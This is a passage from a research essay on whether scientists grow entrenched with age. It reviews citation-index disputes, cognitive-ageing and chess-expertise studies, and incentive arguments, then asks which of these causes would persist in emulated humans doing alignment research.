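- The index picks up referencing practices that have nothing to do with a paper's scientific content.
- Scientists in these countries replace internationally shared references with local ones, which suit local concerns better.

They add that the ten most disruptive countries averaged 2,608 authors and the ten least disruptive averaged 40,348. Chance alone would put small countries at both ends of the ranking, so a systematic difference in citing habits seems more likely, although one or two very large countries in the bottom ten could account for the higher average there. Accepting the index as a measure of innovation for China and India but rejecting it for Iraq would require some independent reason.

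Larrègue and Gingras also object to using one scale for all disciplines. Durkheim and Marx remain among the most cited sociologists in the world, so sociologists who cite old work are not necessarily behind their field. Larrègue and Gingras dispute the study's claim about retirement rules too, partly because the average age of cited references in the United States and the United Kingdom has been rising for decades.

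A bias between countries would not by itself make disruption fall over a scientist's career, since most differences between Iraqi and American papers do not change as the scientist gets older. But the number of references may change. Suppose each paper that cites a work has a 2 percent chance of also citing each of the work's references. If the work has 10 references, about 82 percent of the citing papers will cite none of them. If it has 40, only about 45 percent will cite none. The disruption score, calculated without n_k, drops from 0.63 to −0.11, though readers used both works in the same way. Reference lists have grown over the decades, so a scientist who started in 1970 would tend to get lower scores later for this reason too. Researchers can remove that part of the fall by ranking papers only against others from the same year, but this does not correct for any tendency of experienced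 authors to write longer lists.

### Disruption as use outside the field

One author of the *Science* article has himself proposed another interpretation of the index. In Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Evans and Hongbo Fang sort the citations that a work receives by what else the citing paper cites:

- A *foundational* citation comes from a paper that also cites other papers building on the work, more of them than of the work's own references.
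- An *extensional* citation comes from a paper that cites more of the work's references than of the papers building on it.
- A *generalizing* citation comes from a paper that cites neither, so the work stands alone in its reference list.

About 74 percent of the citations that raise a paper's disruption score were generalizing. For example, a paper on ImageJ, a free program for analysing scientific images, has a very high score because scientists cite it when they use the program and have no reason to cite anything else about it. The 2012 paper on CRISPR gene editing, which led to a Nobel Prize, also has a very high score, but its citations are mostly foundational, because a field of research grew out of it. The disruption index does not distinguish between the two kinds of citation.

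Fang and Evans checked their categories against other evidence. In two sets of citations annotated by purpose, generalizing citations were the most likely to appear where a scientist was simply using something from the cited work. Authors also mentioned work cited this way less often in the text. The foundational measure identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

In a study of 12.9 million papers, Fang and Evans found a weak positive relation between an author's academic age and the foundational measure, and a strong negative one between age and the generalizing measure. On this evidence, older scientists write fewer papers that people in distant fields use as tools or summaries, but are if anything slightly more likely to write papers that others build on. These results do not support the popular view that older scientists stop founding new lines of research.

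The weak positive relation also needs caution because a senior scientist's former students and collaborators cite one another's papers along with the senior scientist's own. These would count as foundational citations whether or not the original idea was important. Fang and Evans developed the categories by examining citation networks and did not register their analysis in advance. They did not write the paper as a reply to Larrègue and Gingras, but they concede much of the pair's point that a high disruption score need not mean that new ideas replaced old ones. The two sides still disagree on whether citations can reveal how scientists use one another's work.

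### Missing references in the databases

Databases often list a paper as having no references when it has many, and such a paper gets the maximum disruption score of 1 if anyone cites it. This has led to a separate dispute over whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline was an artefact of papers with no recorded references, which became rarer over time.

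Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, defend their finding that papers have become less disruptive. They used SciSciNet, the dataset their critics prefer, left out all papers without references, and still found that the average paper's disruption rank fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about 20 percent of the SciSciNet items they could identify were not research but things like editorials, obituaries, books and reviews. The papers without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books. Such non-research items almost never cite anything, and their share of the dataset fell from 40 percent in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010.

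The dispute matters for career studies because a scientist's earliest papers have the oldest records. If those records are the most likely to lack references, the early papers of a scientist who began publishing in 1965 will look disruptive and the later ones will not, even if the work never changed.

The evidence that disruption declines over careers relies on the kind of records that Park and colleagues, the main defenders of the disruption index, consider poor. In defending their own data, they checked SciSciNet against the Web of Science, an older commercial database. References were in the Web of Science but missing from SciSciNet in 19.1 percent of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.2 percent. SciSciNet derives from the Microsoft Academic Graph, which supplied the data for the 2022 preprint, and Kamal and Baten used a later version of SciSciNet.

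Missing reference records probably do not fully explain why older authors' papers score lower on disruption. Fang and Evans limited their age analysis to papers with at least one recorded reference and five citations within five years, and still found that older authors' papers received fewer generalizing citations, the main source of high disruption scores.

### What remains without the index

The finding that scientists' references get older as they age does not depend on the disruption index, and researchers have reached it with different methods. Gingras and colleagues compared the share of cited works that were five years old or younger among Quebec professors of different ages over the same few years, and concluded that older professors were further from the research front. In *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, Milojević (2012) studied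 21,562 authors in leading journals and found that senior authors cited a larger share of old, foundational works. In the preprint, Cui, Wu and Evans tracked the same scientists over time and checked their results in the Web of Science.

As with output, one of these methods can confuse ageing with differences between generations, and the other can confuse it with changes in all of science. Larrègue and Gingras are right that everyone's references have been getting older. But both methods show older references among older scientists, so neither error is likely to explain the whole result. The size of the effect is less certain, and some of the one-month increase per career year probably reflects the general trend.

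The studies disagree about the start of a career. Quebec professors cited newer and newer work until age 40, whereas Cui, Wu and Evans found that references got older from the beginning. The Quebec study measured age since birth rather than career age, and a professor of 30 may already have published for several years, but that would not explain why the trends run in opposite directions. The studies agree about the second half of a career.

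It is harder to judge whether older references are a sign of entrenchment, because an older scientist may cite an old paper out of loyalty or because it is still the best source. In 2008 Gingras took older references as strong evidence that a scientist was far from the research front, but in 2026 he and Larrègue objected to the assumption that citing recent work is better. Milojević concluded that the scientists pushing the research front were the productive and highly collaborative ones, regardless of age.

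Packalen and Bhattacharya provide the better evidence on this point because they measured whether papers used recent ideas, not how old the references were. By that measure, openness fell by roughly a third over forty years, although the gap between the youngest and oldest researchers was only seven percentage points. The evidence on criticism of younger authors also doesn't depend on the index, but it is much weaker because of problems with the preprint's categories.

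All of these studies can observe only people who keep publishing. Gerald Marschke, an economist who studied creativity in scientific careers, says in Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* that older scientists are the ones who "have stood the test of time". Asia Business Daily reports a suggestion from outside scientists that disruptive researchers may leave academia earlier. That would make older scientists look more conservative as a group even if no individual had changed. Early departures cannot explain the fall among the 64,385 scientists whom Cui and colleagues followed for forty years, since those people stayed. But if disruptive researchers do leave earlier, the scientists with the longest careers were a cautious group to begin with, and their record may not show how bolder researchers would have changed had they stayed as long.

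## Why scientists' commitments harden with experience

Citation records show that scientists go on citing what was new when they entered their field, but not why. The habits that come with expertise could be responsible. This explanation has the best experimental support, although the most skilled people in those experiments were the least affected. The brain also ages, but for most of a career the effect seems too slight to explain much. Scientists may also resist a theory that would make their skills worthless or damage a reputation built on the old view, which is plausible but rests mainly on indirect evidence. Or they may be cautious for good reasons, which isn't entrenchment, though an observer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

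### Ageing of the brain

According to Nintil, Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley joked that men of science ought to be strangled at sixty, before age hardened them against new truths. The modern form of this idea starts from the difference between fluid and crystallized abilities. In *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, fluid abilities include speed, memory and abstract reasoning, while crystallized abilities consist of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, numeracy and expertise in a subject. Someone who meets an unfamiliar theory has to reason about it before knowing much about it. If their reasoning weakens while their knowledge of the old theory stays intact, the old theory becomes easier to think with than the new one.

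The two kinds of ability seem to age differently. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scores of 1,660 American adults on the newest edition of the Wechsler intelligence test, weighted so that every age group had the same mix of education. The scale sets the average for people aged 25 to 34 at about 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Age | Fluid reasoning | Processing speed | Verbal comprehension |
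|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 101.2 | 103.5 | 100.9 |
| 45–54 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 103.7 |
| 65–69 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 103.3 |
| 75–79 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 103.5 |
| 85–90 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 94.1 |

Fluid reasoning is highest in the youngest group and about 0.8 standard deviations lower in the late sixties. Verbal comprehension peaks between 45 and 54 and barely drops before 80. Individuals vary widely around these averages. If fluid reasoning scores follow a bell curve, roughly one in five people in their late sixties still reasons better than the average person in their early twenties.

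In this comparison, as in the one of Quebec professors, differences between generations can look like effects of ageing. Winter and colleagues corrected for education but could not correct for every other difference. Studies that test the same people twice tend to find less decline. *Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank* examines people who were 38 to 73 when they joined a large British health study. It concludes that decline before 65 is "evident but small" and that much of the gap between age groups may come from differences between generations.

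*Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results of 3,263 Germans who took literacy and numeracy tests twice, three and a half years apart. On average, literacy rose until age 46 and numeracy until 41. Among employed people who used these skills more than the median at work and at home, a group that presumably includes scientists, neither skill declined on average up to 65, the oldest age in the data. Among those who used them less, decline began in the mid-thirties.

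This is encouraging for ageing scientists, but literacy and numeracy are crystallized skills, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning holds up. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people whose skills last may keep jobs that use them. Retesting also introduces bias, because people may do better on a test they have taken before. Nintil's reviewer weighed both kinds of study and sided with the researchers who think fluid intelligence starts to fall in the thirties, whatever a person does for a living. Gignac (2025), in *Worried about turning 60?*, thinks overall psychological functioning peaks between 55 and 60. Both can be true, because overall functioning can improve while one part of it gets worse.

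None of these studies tested whether people with weaker fluid reasoning are slower to accept new theories. Dietrich and Srinivasan came closer in a 2011 study that Nintil reviews. They dated the insights that led to Nobel Prizes, rather than the later publications, and found that most came to people in their twenties and early thirties. They credited a nimble prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning and reasoning. But they also found that ideas worth a Nobel Prize came most often in a scientist's first year in a field and became much rarer after the second decade. People usually enter a field when they are young, so being new to the field would produce much the same age pattern as having a young brain. Two results described earlier also count against ageing as the main cause. The first geologists to work with moving continents were older than their colleagues, and outsiders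 moved into a dead star scientist's subfields mostly when the star had died before 61.

The personality trait of openness to experience, roughly an appetite for new ideas and activities, may help explain why some scientists are more stubborn than others, but it does little to explain why one person would become more stubborn between 35 and 60. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), which pooled 92 samples of people followed over time, found that openness rises in adolescence and falls in old age, so it changes little over most of a working life. A later analysis, *Personality stability and change*, found that people's rank relative to others on such traits settles in young adulthood. A scientist who is more open than her colleagues at 35 will usually still be more open than them at 60.

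Openness may fall late in life partly because people expect to have fewer years left, and not just because the brain wears out. In *Gene-Environment Covariance as a Mechanism of Declines in Openness in Late Adulthood*, Beam and Sharp (2020) start from the idea that people seek out less novelty when they see less time ahead of them. They examined this in 822 pairs of Swedish twins, comparing twins who were nearer to death with co-twins who were further from it. The effect is hard to separate from that of failing health, which also comes before death. If the idea is right, though, even a healthy scientist close to retirement might become less open.

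### Habits of expertise

Lavoisier blamed resistance to his chemistry on practice rather than age. He wrote that the human mind "gets creased into a way of seeing things", so people who have spent most of a career with one view of nature find it hard to adopt another. Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this, the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind at once and keeps people from finding a better one.

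Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring out water with jugs. One long method solved the first five puzzles. It also solved the next two, but more than 80 percent of people missed a much shorter method that worked for those. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

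Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, ran the test on strong chess players, whose ratings measure their skill precisely. In the position they used, White could win in five moves by "smothered mate", a famous sequence that sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces, or in three moves by a less familiar route. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. They all saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter.

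All the Grand Masters, the strongest players, found the shorter win, as did 50 percent of the International Masters and 18 percent of the Masters. None of the Candidate Masters found it, though they were about three standard deviations above the average rated player. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter win found it.

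Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to weaker players to measure how much the familiar idea had hurt performance. Players two standard deviations above average did about as well on it as the International Masters, who were five above, had done on the original. The gap was also about three standard deviations at each lower skill level. A player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating the stronger one.

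Players who missed the shorter win had tried to find it. They searched for about eight or nine seconds before giving up, while the Grand Masters found it in a median of seven. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up in which researchers tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters as they worked. The players said they were looking for alternatives, and they were sincere, but they kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate they had already found. Experts also fail to anticipate the problem. Twelve experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, when none had.

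In another chess experiment, which is closer to a scientific controversy, Bilalić and colleagues gave three positions to twelve specialists in one line of play. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, so the players correctly rejected the plan. In the third, the piece was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan sound again. Four of the five Grand Masters saw this, but the other eight players did not, although most of them mentioned the right plan before discarding it. Similarly, a geologist who rejected continental drift in the 1920s because it had no workable mechanism had a good reason at the time, but he risked continuing to reject it after that reason no longer applied.

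The most skilled players in these experiments were the best at resisting the familiar solution, so the results don't support the simple view that more expertise means more rigidity. The pattern held when Bilalić and colleagues used more ordinary positions and asked only for the best move. When players did not see the best move at once, the strongest group eventually found it in 11 of 12 cases, the Masters in 13 of 24 and the Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players have so much well-organised knowledge that even a rare solution comes to mind within seconds.

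That explanation also limits how far the result applies to science. The shorter win was a pattern that every player in the study knew well enough to find once the distraction was removed. A new theory isn't in anybody's memory, so a great physicist may not have the advantage that a Grand Master has. Skill also differs from years of experience, since a Grand Master may be younger than a Candidate Master who has played all his life. The experiments show that a familiar idea can blind an expert and that skill protects against this, but they don't show that the blindness grows over a career.

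Studies outside chess are weaker evidence because, as Bilalić and colleagues point out, the participants were not experts in the task they were given. People who knew more about baseball did worse on a word puzzle when their knowledge suggested wrong answers, and waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than others at judging the angle of water in a tilted glass. In management research, Dane's *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's mental frameworks for a field. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on the work environment and on where people direct their attention as well as on expertise, and so is avoidable. His argument is theoretical, but it fits the chess results, in which equally expert players found or missed the same move depending on what else was on the board.

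### Skills that a new theory would make worthless

A scientist who agrees that a new theory is better may still publish less after switching to it. Suppose a veteran writes four papers a year with the old methods and a newcomer writes two. Either can spend a year learning the new methods, writing nothing, and then write three papers a year. The newcomer makes up the loss in two more years and comes out ahead after that. The veteran loses four papers in the first year and one more every year after. If the new methods allowed five papers a year, the veteran would need four years to make up the loss, so switching would increase total output only for a veteran with more than five working years left.

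Two scientists can hold the same opinion of a new theory and reason equally well, yet have different incentives to adopt it. Switching is less worthwhile the more of their training the theory replaces and the less time they have left to use the new training, so experienced scientists near retirement have the least reason to switch. This also explains why a scientist's work may change later than their opinions.

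The best evidence comes from cases in which knowledge lost its value suddenly, such as the early years of quantum mechanics, when physicists did their prize-winning work unusually young. Bilalić and colleagues describe a small experimental parallel in bridge. When Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to changes in the game's deeper structure, but they still played the modified game better. Veterans may therefore keep enough of their skills to stay ahead even after a change that damages them.

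Many scientists can also delegate instead of learning a new technique themselves. A laboratory head can hire a student who knows it, but a theorist who works alone can't. If scientists' fear of their skills becoming obsolete matters much, theorists should be slower than laboratory heads of the same age to switch to a new approach, though switching may also be easier for them because they have no equipment to replace.

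### Reputation, students and funding

An eminent scientist has more than skills invested in a theory. Students have based their theses on it, grants depend on it, and colleagues know the scientist for establishing it. Mercier suggests that educated readers found Planck's remark easier to accept because Kuhn had pointed out that established scientists have an incentive to resist a new theory rather than throw away their life's work. The incentive is obvious, but it's harder to show that scientists act on it. People who dislike a senior opponent's view tend to attribute it to his interests, which they can do even when his arguments are good.

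Institutions can protect the old view even if no individual scientist is stubborn. Nintil notes that grant reviewers may use an applicant's reputation as a guide to the quality of a proposal. This makes some sense, since people who have done good work are likely to do more of it. But newcomers then can't get the grants they need to build a reputation. Nintil also reports an exception at the NIH's dental institute, where new investigators were twice as likely as others to win funding.

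The strongest objection is that reputation also gives scientists freedom, as Messeri argued about the older pioneers of plate tectonics. Nintil cites John Goodenough, a pioneer of the lithium-ion battery, who did his Nobel-winning work when he was over 50. At 98 he was still running his laboratory and had recently promoted an unorthodox battery design that might violate the laws of thermodynamics. One case is weak evidence, and few scientists have the security of a Nobel Prize, but Sulloway's pooled data also don't suggest that eminence generally makes scientists more cautious.

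Whether reputation makes a scientist bold or cautious probably depends on whose theory is being challenged. Goodenough was promoting his own new idea, and most of the older geologists had not invented the fixed-earth theory they gave up. A better test would follow the people who created a theory, or are best known for it, and compare them with equally eminent colleagues who only used it.

### Reasonable caution

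A veteran may also be slow to change because the evidence, as far as they can judge, still favours the old theory. Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a degree of belief, makes the point precisely. Suppose a newcomer thinks the old theory ten times as likely to be right as its rival, and a veteran thinks it a thousand times as likely. A series of independent experiments then favours the rival, and each result is three times as probable if the rival is right as if the old theory is. The rule is

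odds for the old theory after *n* experiments = starting odds ÷ 3ⁿ

| Experiments | Newcomer's odds | Veteran's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 for the old theory | 1,000 to 1 for the old theory |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1 for the old theory | 111 to 1 for the old theory |
| 3 | 2.7 to 1 for the rival | 37 to 1 for the old theory |
| 6 | 73 to 1 for the rival | 1.4 to 1 for the old theory |
| 7 | 219 to 1 for the rival | 2.2 to 1 for the rival |

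The newcomer switches theories after three experiments and the veteran after seven, although they interpret every result the same way and neither makes a mistake. After the fifth experiment, an observer would see an old scientist clinging to a theory that a young one had abandoned.

The delay also depends on the strength of the evidence. If each experiment favoured the rival by 100 to 1, the newcomer would switch after one experiment and the veteran after two. The weaker the evidence, the longer the generations disagree. The strength of the sea-floor evidence may partly explain why earth scientists of all ages converted within a few years of its arrival.

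The calculation justifies the veteran's commitment only if the starting odds of 1,000 to 1 were reasonable. They could be, since a scientist who began with no preference and saw ten successes, each favouring the old theory by 2 to 1, would reach odds of 1,024 to 1. But the newcomer can read about the same successes in a textbook. *Science Progresses One Funeral At A Time*, a blog post on generational conflict in science, argues that the two can know the same facts and still weigh them differently. The veteran remembers how surprising the theory's successes were, while the newcomer takes them for granted and mostly notices its failures. The post concludes that neither is wrong, because the weight of evidence always depends on a person's expectations and experience.

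Under Bayes' rule, two scientists who start from the same odds and have the same evidence should end up with the same odds, whether they learned the evidence in a laboratory or from a book. If a veteran is more confident in a theory only because its early successes were more exciting to live through than to read about, that is a bias, and so is a newcomer's tendency to discount those successes because they are familiar. Greater confidence is reasonable when the veteran knows something that textbooks leave out. For example, someone who has watched a dozen apparent refutations turn out to be faulty equipment has some reason to doubt the next one.

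Caution becomes entrenchment when the veteran explains away part of every unwelcome result. If an experiment that should count 3 to 1 counts only 1.2 to 1, a veteran starting from 1,000 to 1 needs 38 experiments to change sides instead of seven. Misreading results in this way can delay a change of mind for the rest of a career, whereas high starting odds alone delay it by a fixed number of experiments.

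People do misread results in this way. Bilalić and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts whose predictions had failed kept their theories and discounted the evidence. They also cite a 1979 study in which people held evidence for their own view to a lower standard than evidence against it. They suspect that the mechanism in the chess experiments causes many such biases, because a favoured idea steers attention towards whatever fits it. However, eye movements over a chessboard are only indirect evidence of how people judge theories.

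### Why a community may need stubborn members

Even a scientist who holds out for bad reasons may be useful to everyone else. Karl Popper famously said that scientists should try to refute their theories, but like Kuhn, he saw some value in stubbornness. He allowed that dogmatic scientists are useful because if people give up a theory at the first criticism, nobody learns how strong it was.

Imre Lakatos made this part of a general account of science. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of claims that its members agree not to abandon and a surrounding layer of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He considered the adjustments respectable as long as they led to successful new predictions, and called a programme degenerating if they only patched up failures. But he thought a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no time limit for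 it. The missing limit is the weak point in his defence, since nearly any holdout can claim to be waiting for a recovery.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community does better when its members divide their efforts between rival approaches, even if everyone agrees which one is more promising. Suppose 100 scientists could work on either of two approaches to a problem. If all of them take the better approach, it has a 70 percent chance of success. If 20 of them work on the weaker approach instead, the better one's chance falls only to 68 percent, and the weaker one has a 25 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.32 × 0.75), or 76 percent.

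If all the scientists cared only about choosing the approach more likely to succeed, they might all choose the same one and lose those six points. Kitcher concluded that less noble motives, such as the hope of winning a prize that few others are pursuing, can lead to a better division of scientists between the approaches. An ageing professor who sticks with the unpopular approach out of pride may also improve the division.

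But this works only while the stubborn are a minority. In the same example, suppose 80 scientists stay with the weaker approach, giving it a 29 percent chance of success, and 20 take the better one, giving it a 45 percent chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.71 × 0.55), or 61 percent, which is lower than if nobody had been stubborn. The argument also applies only to what people should work on, not to what they should believe. A scientist can keep developing a theory while telling her students that she thinks it is probably false.

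### Telling the causes apart

In an ordinary career, age, experience and professional standing increase together. Someone who starts at 25 has thirty years of practice at 55, and probably a chair, a laboratory and former students as well. A study that finds older scientists more conservative therefore can't show which of these is responsible, even if it controls perfectly for differences between generations. Career changers, such as Kuhn's example of a fifty-year-old chemist who moves into biology, help to separate age from experience in a field. Experience is harder to separate from reasonable caution, because scientists form habits and gather evidence over the same years.

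| Cause | What it mainly follows | Observation that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of the brain | Birth age | Among scientists who entered a field in the same year, those who were older when they entered take up new theories later. |
| Habits of expertise | Years of experience within one framework | Veterans miss a better explanation when the familiar one is available and find it when the familiar one is ruled out. |
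| Skills that would lose their value | Years of experience, and years left to work | Among equally experienced scientists, those whose methods carry over to the new theory switch sooner than those whose methods don't. |
| Reputation, students and funding | Social position | Eminent scientists accept the new theory in anonymous surveys before they accept it in print, and others show no such gap. |
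| Reasonable caution | Years of experience, through the evidence gathered | Veterans and newcomers start from different odds but change them by the same factor after each new result. |

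## Which causes would remain in emulated alignment researchers

Emulations could be spared the ageing of the brain, but ageing seems to explain little of human scientists' entrenchment. The habits of expertise and the confidence that comes from years of evidence would carry over with the brain's wiring. Past investment in skills and reputation might matter more or less than it does now, depending on how long the researchers expected to work and who ran their group. At a speed-up of 1,000, hardly any new evidence would reach the researchers while they worked, a difficulty human scientists don't have. These are all inferences from human scientists.

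### Proposals to put emulated people to work on alignment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed whole brain emulation as a possible route to safe AI, partly because an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copied. Engineers would have to work out how to give human motives to an AI built from scratch. He also worried that emulation research might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without human motives. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that groups of emulations could coordinate unusually well, because their members could be copied, deleted and restored.

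Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, went further and proposed using emulated people, or close imitations of them, to speed up alignment research. He thinks a scanned and sped-up copy of a person may be the only example of a more capable mind that shares the goals of a less capable one. Because nobody can make such a scan yet, he would train a model from scratch to predict what one person does, using recordings of the person's brain activity to make the prediction easier. Training would use older and older recordings, so that the model had to predict a choice instead of detecting one the person had just made. With enough computing power, the imitation could then run faster than the person, and Wyeth mentions doing alignment research at perhaps 100 times today's speed. He sees this as a way forward only if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research in the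 meantime.

Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He says that running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, but that a competent scheme would avoid this. He expects the copy to drift from the original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

Some commenters on the post were more worried about drift. One was fairly sure his values had changed in ten years and expected a faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse how their values change, and that minds are much more stable once they mature. A critic could still imagine being horrified by the person he might become after hundreds of years.

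The worry in these replies is that emulated researchers would change too much, while entrenchment means changing too little. The same researcher could do both over forty subjective years, coming to care about different things but still explaining every result with the theory he started with.

Another commenter raised a concern closer to entrenchment, that an emulated person might be unable to make the philosophical progress the work requires, or might not be inclined to try. Wyeth replied that the organisers could choose the first few batches of people for philosophical competence so that no misconception got "locked in", and that he saw no particular risk of this in his plan. The commenter objected that such people would not be representative, since philosophical competence tends to go with atheism, for example. Selecting people this way could also make entrenchment worse, because those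 who pass the same test may share blind spots.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is mainly about getting AI systems to do the research, but it discusses emulation as one of several alternatives. Emulated humans might have human-like values by default, which would help if people can't work out how to give AI systems such values, and they could supply fast labour that is easy to scale up. But Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on emulation, partly because achieving it might require a long slowdown in AI development.

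These proposals mainly assume that emulated people would keep human motives. The economist Robin Hanson has directly answered a separate question, whether they would stay open to new theories.

### Hanson's argument that emulated minds become inflexible

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a future economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson thinks that brains lose flexibility as they adapt to a particular environment. After a few subjective centuries, an em could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire, probably to a much slower and cheaper speed. The em would become inflexible because of what it had learned, not because of its hardware, which the owner can replace.

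Hanson's estimates of an em's useful career vary. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts it at perhaps one subjective century. He gives a similar figure on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, and adds that a typical em, running about 1,000 times faster than a human, would live through that century in roughly a month. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, a later blog post, he describes the book's estimate of a few centuries as a guess.

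The guess rests on a general hypothesis from Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* that the more a system adapts to one setting, the more fragile it becomes and the harder it is to adapt to another. He says he sees this tendency in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells. His explanation distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without touching the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. As content accumulates, more of it depends on the architecture, so the architecture gets harder to change.

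A researcher's framework could work in the same way. Suppose an alignment researcher assumes that the main problem is writing down the right goal for an AI system. She can add results about goals for decades without trouble. If the main problem turned out to be that training produces systems with goals nobody wrote down, she would have to rethink most of those results, and she would have more to rethink in year forty than in year five.

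In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Lemire (2015) disagreed with Hanson about software. His examples include Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds wrote for one kind of personal computer. After decades of updates, it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire thinks old programming languages also generally perform better than new ones, because people have had time to improve them.

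Hanson replied that such systems last because their core architecture suits a stable problem. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since anyone can explain an old system that adapts well by saying its architecture must have suited its problem. Hanson's reply also implies that emulated researchers who began with a good framework could use it productively for a very long time. The danger is that they would start with a bad one, since alignment is a young field and nobody knows which frameworks are good. Lemire concedes that brains suffer from something like technical debt, the programmers' term for quick fixes that work but leave a program hard to improve.

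Commenters on Hanson's post disagreed about whether Planck's principle supports his hypothesis. One defender cited it as evidence that people lose flexibility for reasons other than biological ageing. Another commenter thought that declining fluid intelligence and the incentive to defend a theory one has spent a career on explained Planck's observation without any metaphor about "rot". If ageing and incentives alone explain entrenchment, an emulation with neither would stay flexible, but if Hanson is right, it would become inflexible anyway.

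Planck's principle gives Hanson's case little support, because most scientists in the best-studied controversies changed their minds. The chess experiments are better evidence for him, since old age did not cause the players' failure to see better moves, but they did not test whether the effect grows over the years. Hanson's hypothesis is plausible, but no measurement supports a limit of 100 years rather than 50 or 500.

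Hanson is also less pessimistic about groups than about individuals. He notes that some generalist species have stayed adaptable over very long periods even though their individual members age and die. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, he expects em culture to have plenty of time to adapt, since typical ems would experience thousands of subjective years. But that forecast is for an economy in which young workers keep replacing inflexible ones. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, an em that could no longer earn its running costs would be erased unless it had saved enough for a slow retirement. A research group with a fixed membership would not have this turnover.

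### What would carry over from a human career

**Ageing of the brain.** If the model leaves out the processes that damage an ageing brain, the emulation will not age further, but it will keep the effects of ageing from before the scan. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, so the first emulated researchers would probably be middle-aged or older. A copy of a typical person in their late sixties would start with fluid reasoning about 0.8 standard deviations below that of people in their early twenties, and would stay at that level.

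It may also be hard to decide what to leave out, because neuroscientists would have to tell damage apart from the changes that come from learning, which the model has to include. Even then, the gain might be small, since reasoning declines only slightly over most of a working life. Emulation might also remove one psychological effect of ageing. If people lose their appetite for novelty partly because they expect to die soon, someone who expected to live for centuries might keep it.

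**Habits of expertise** would remain, because an accurate emulation has to reproduce what the person has learned, including which ideas come to mind first. They would also keep developing. The explanation of why chess players overlook a better move does not depend on the brain being made of cells.

This is less certain for the kind of imitation Wyeth proposes. A trained model might match a person well for half a minute, yet learn from experience differently than people do. Over decades it could become more rigid than the person, or less, and evidence from human careers would be of little help in predicting which. Wyeth thinks that running an emulation safely for a long time would require a good theory of how a system that keeps learning will behave in new circumstances.

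**Skills that a new theory would make worthless.** This cause might weaken, mainly because emulated researchers could have more time to benefit from switching theories. The veteran in the earlier example could go from four papers a year to five after a year without any, which isn't worth doing three years before retirement. An emulated researcher with a century ahead would write 495 papers instead of 400 by switching. Hanson adds that training gets cheaper when one emulation can learn something and then make many copies of itself.

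The incentive to avoid retraining late in a career returns if the researchers know when the project will end. If the organisers have paid for forty subjective years, the researchers have no selfish reason to retrain in the last five. If a veteran would be less productive with the new methods than with the old ones, no amount of extra time would make switching worthwhile.

**Accumulated evidence.** An emulated researcher would keep the evidence behind the original's opinions, and with it the reasonable caution of a veteran. If the organisers make fifty copies of one scientist who thinks a theory is a thousand times as likely to be right as its rival, the copies will agree, but they will still amount to one opinion. Their views may diverge as they gain different experience, but an outsider who counted each copy as a separate opinion in the first few years would greatly overestimate the support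 for the theory.

**Reputation, students and funding.** Emulated researchers would not need salaries or university posts, but they would need computing time, and whoever allocates it could hold as much power as the head of a large laboratory. Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status, and managers to be among the fastest.

Outsiders could do little to correct this. At a speed-up of 1,000, a supervisor who checked on the group monthly would have more than eighty years of work to review each time, and any dispute about a member's treatment might be decades old. The group's senior members would probably settle most disputes themselves. The organisers could give everyone equal computing time and no titles, but nobody knows whether informal rank would develop anyway among people who had worked together for decades.

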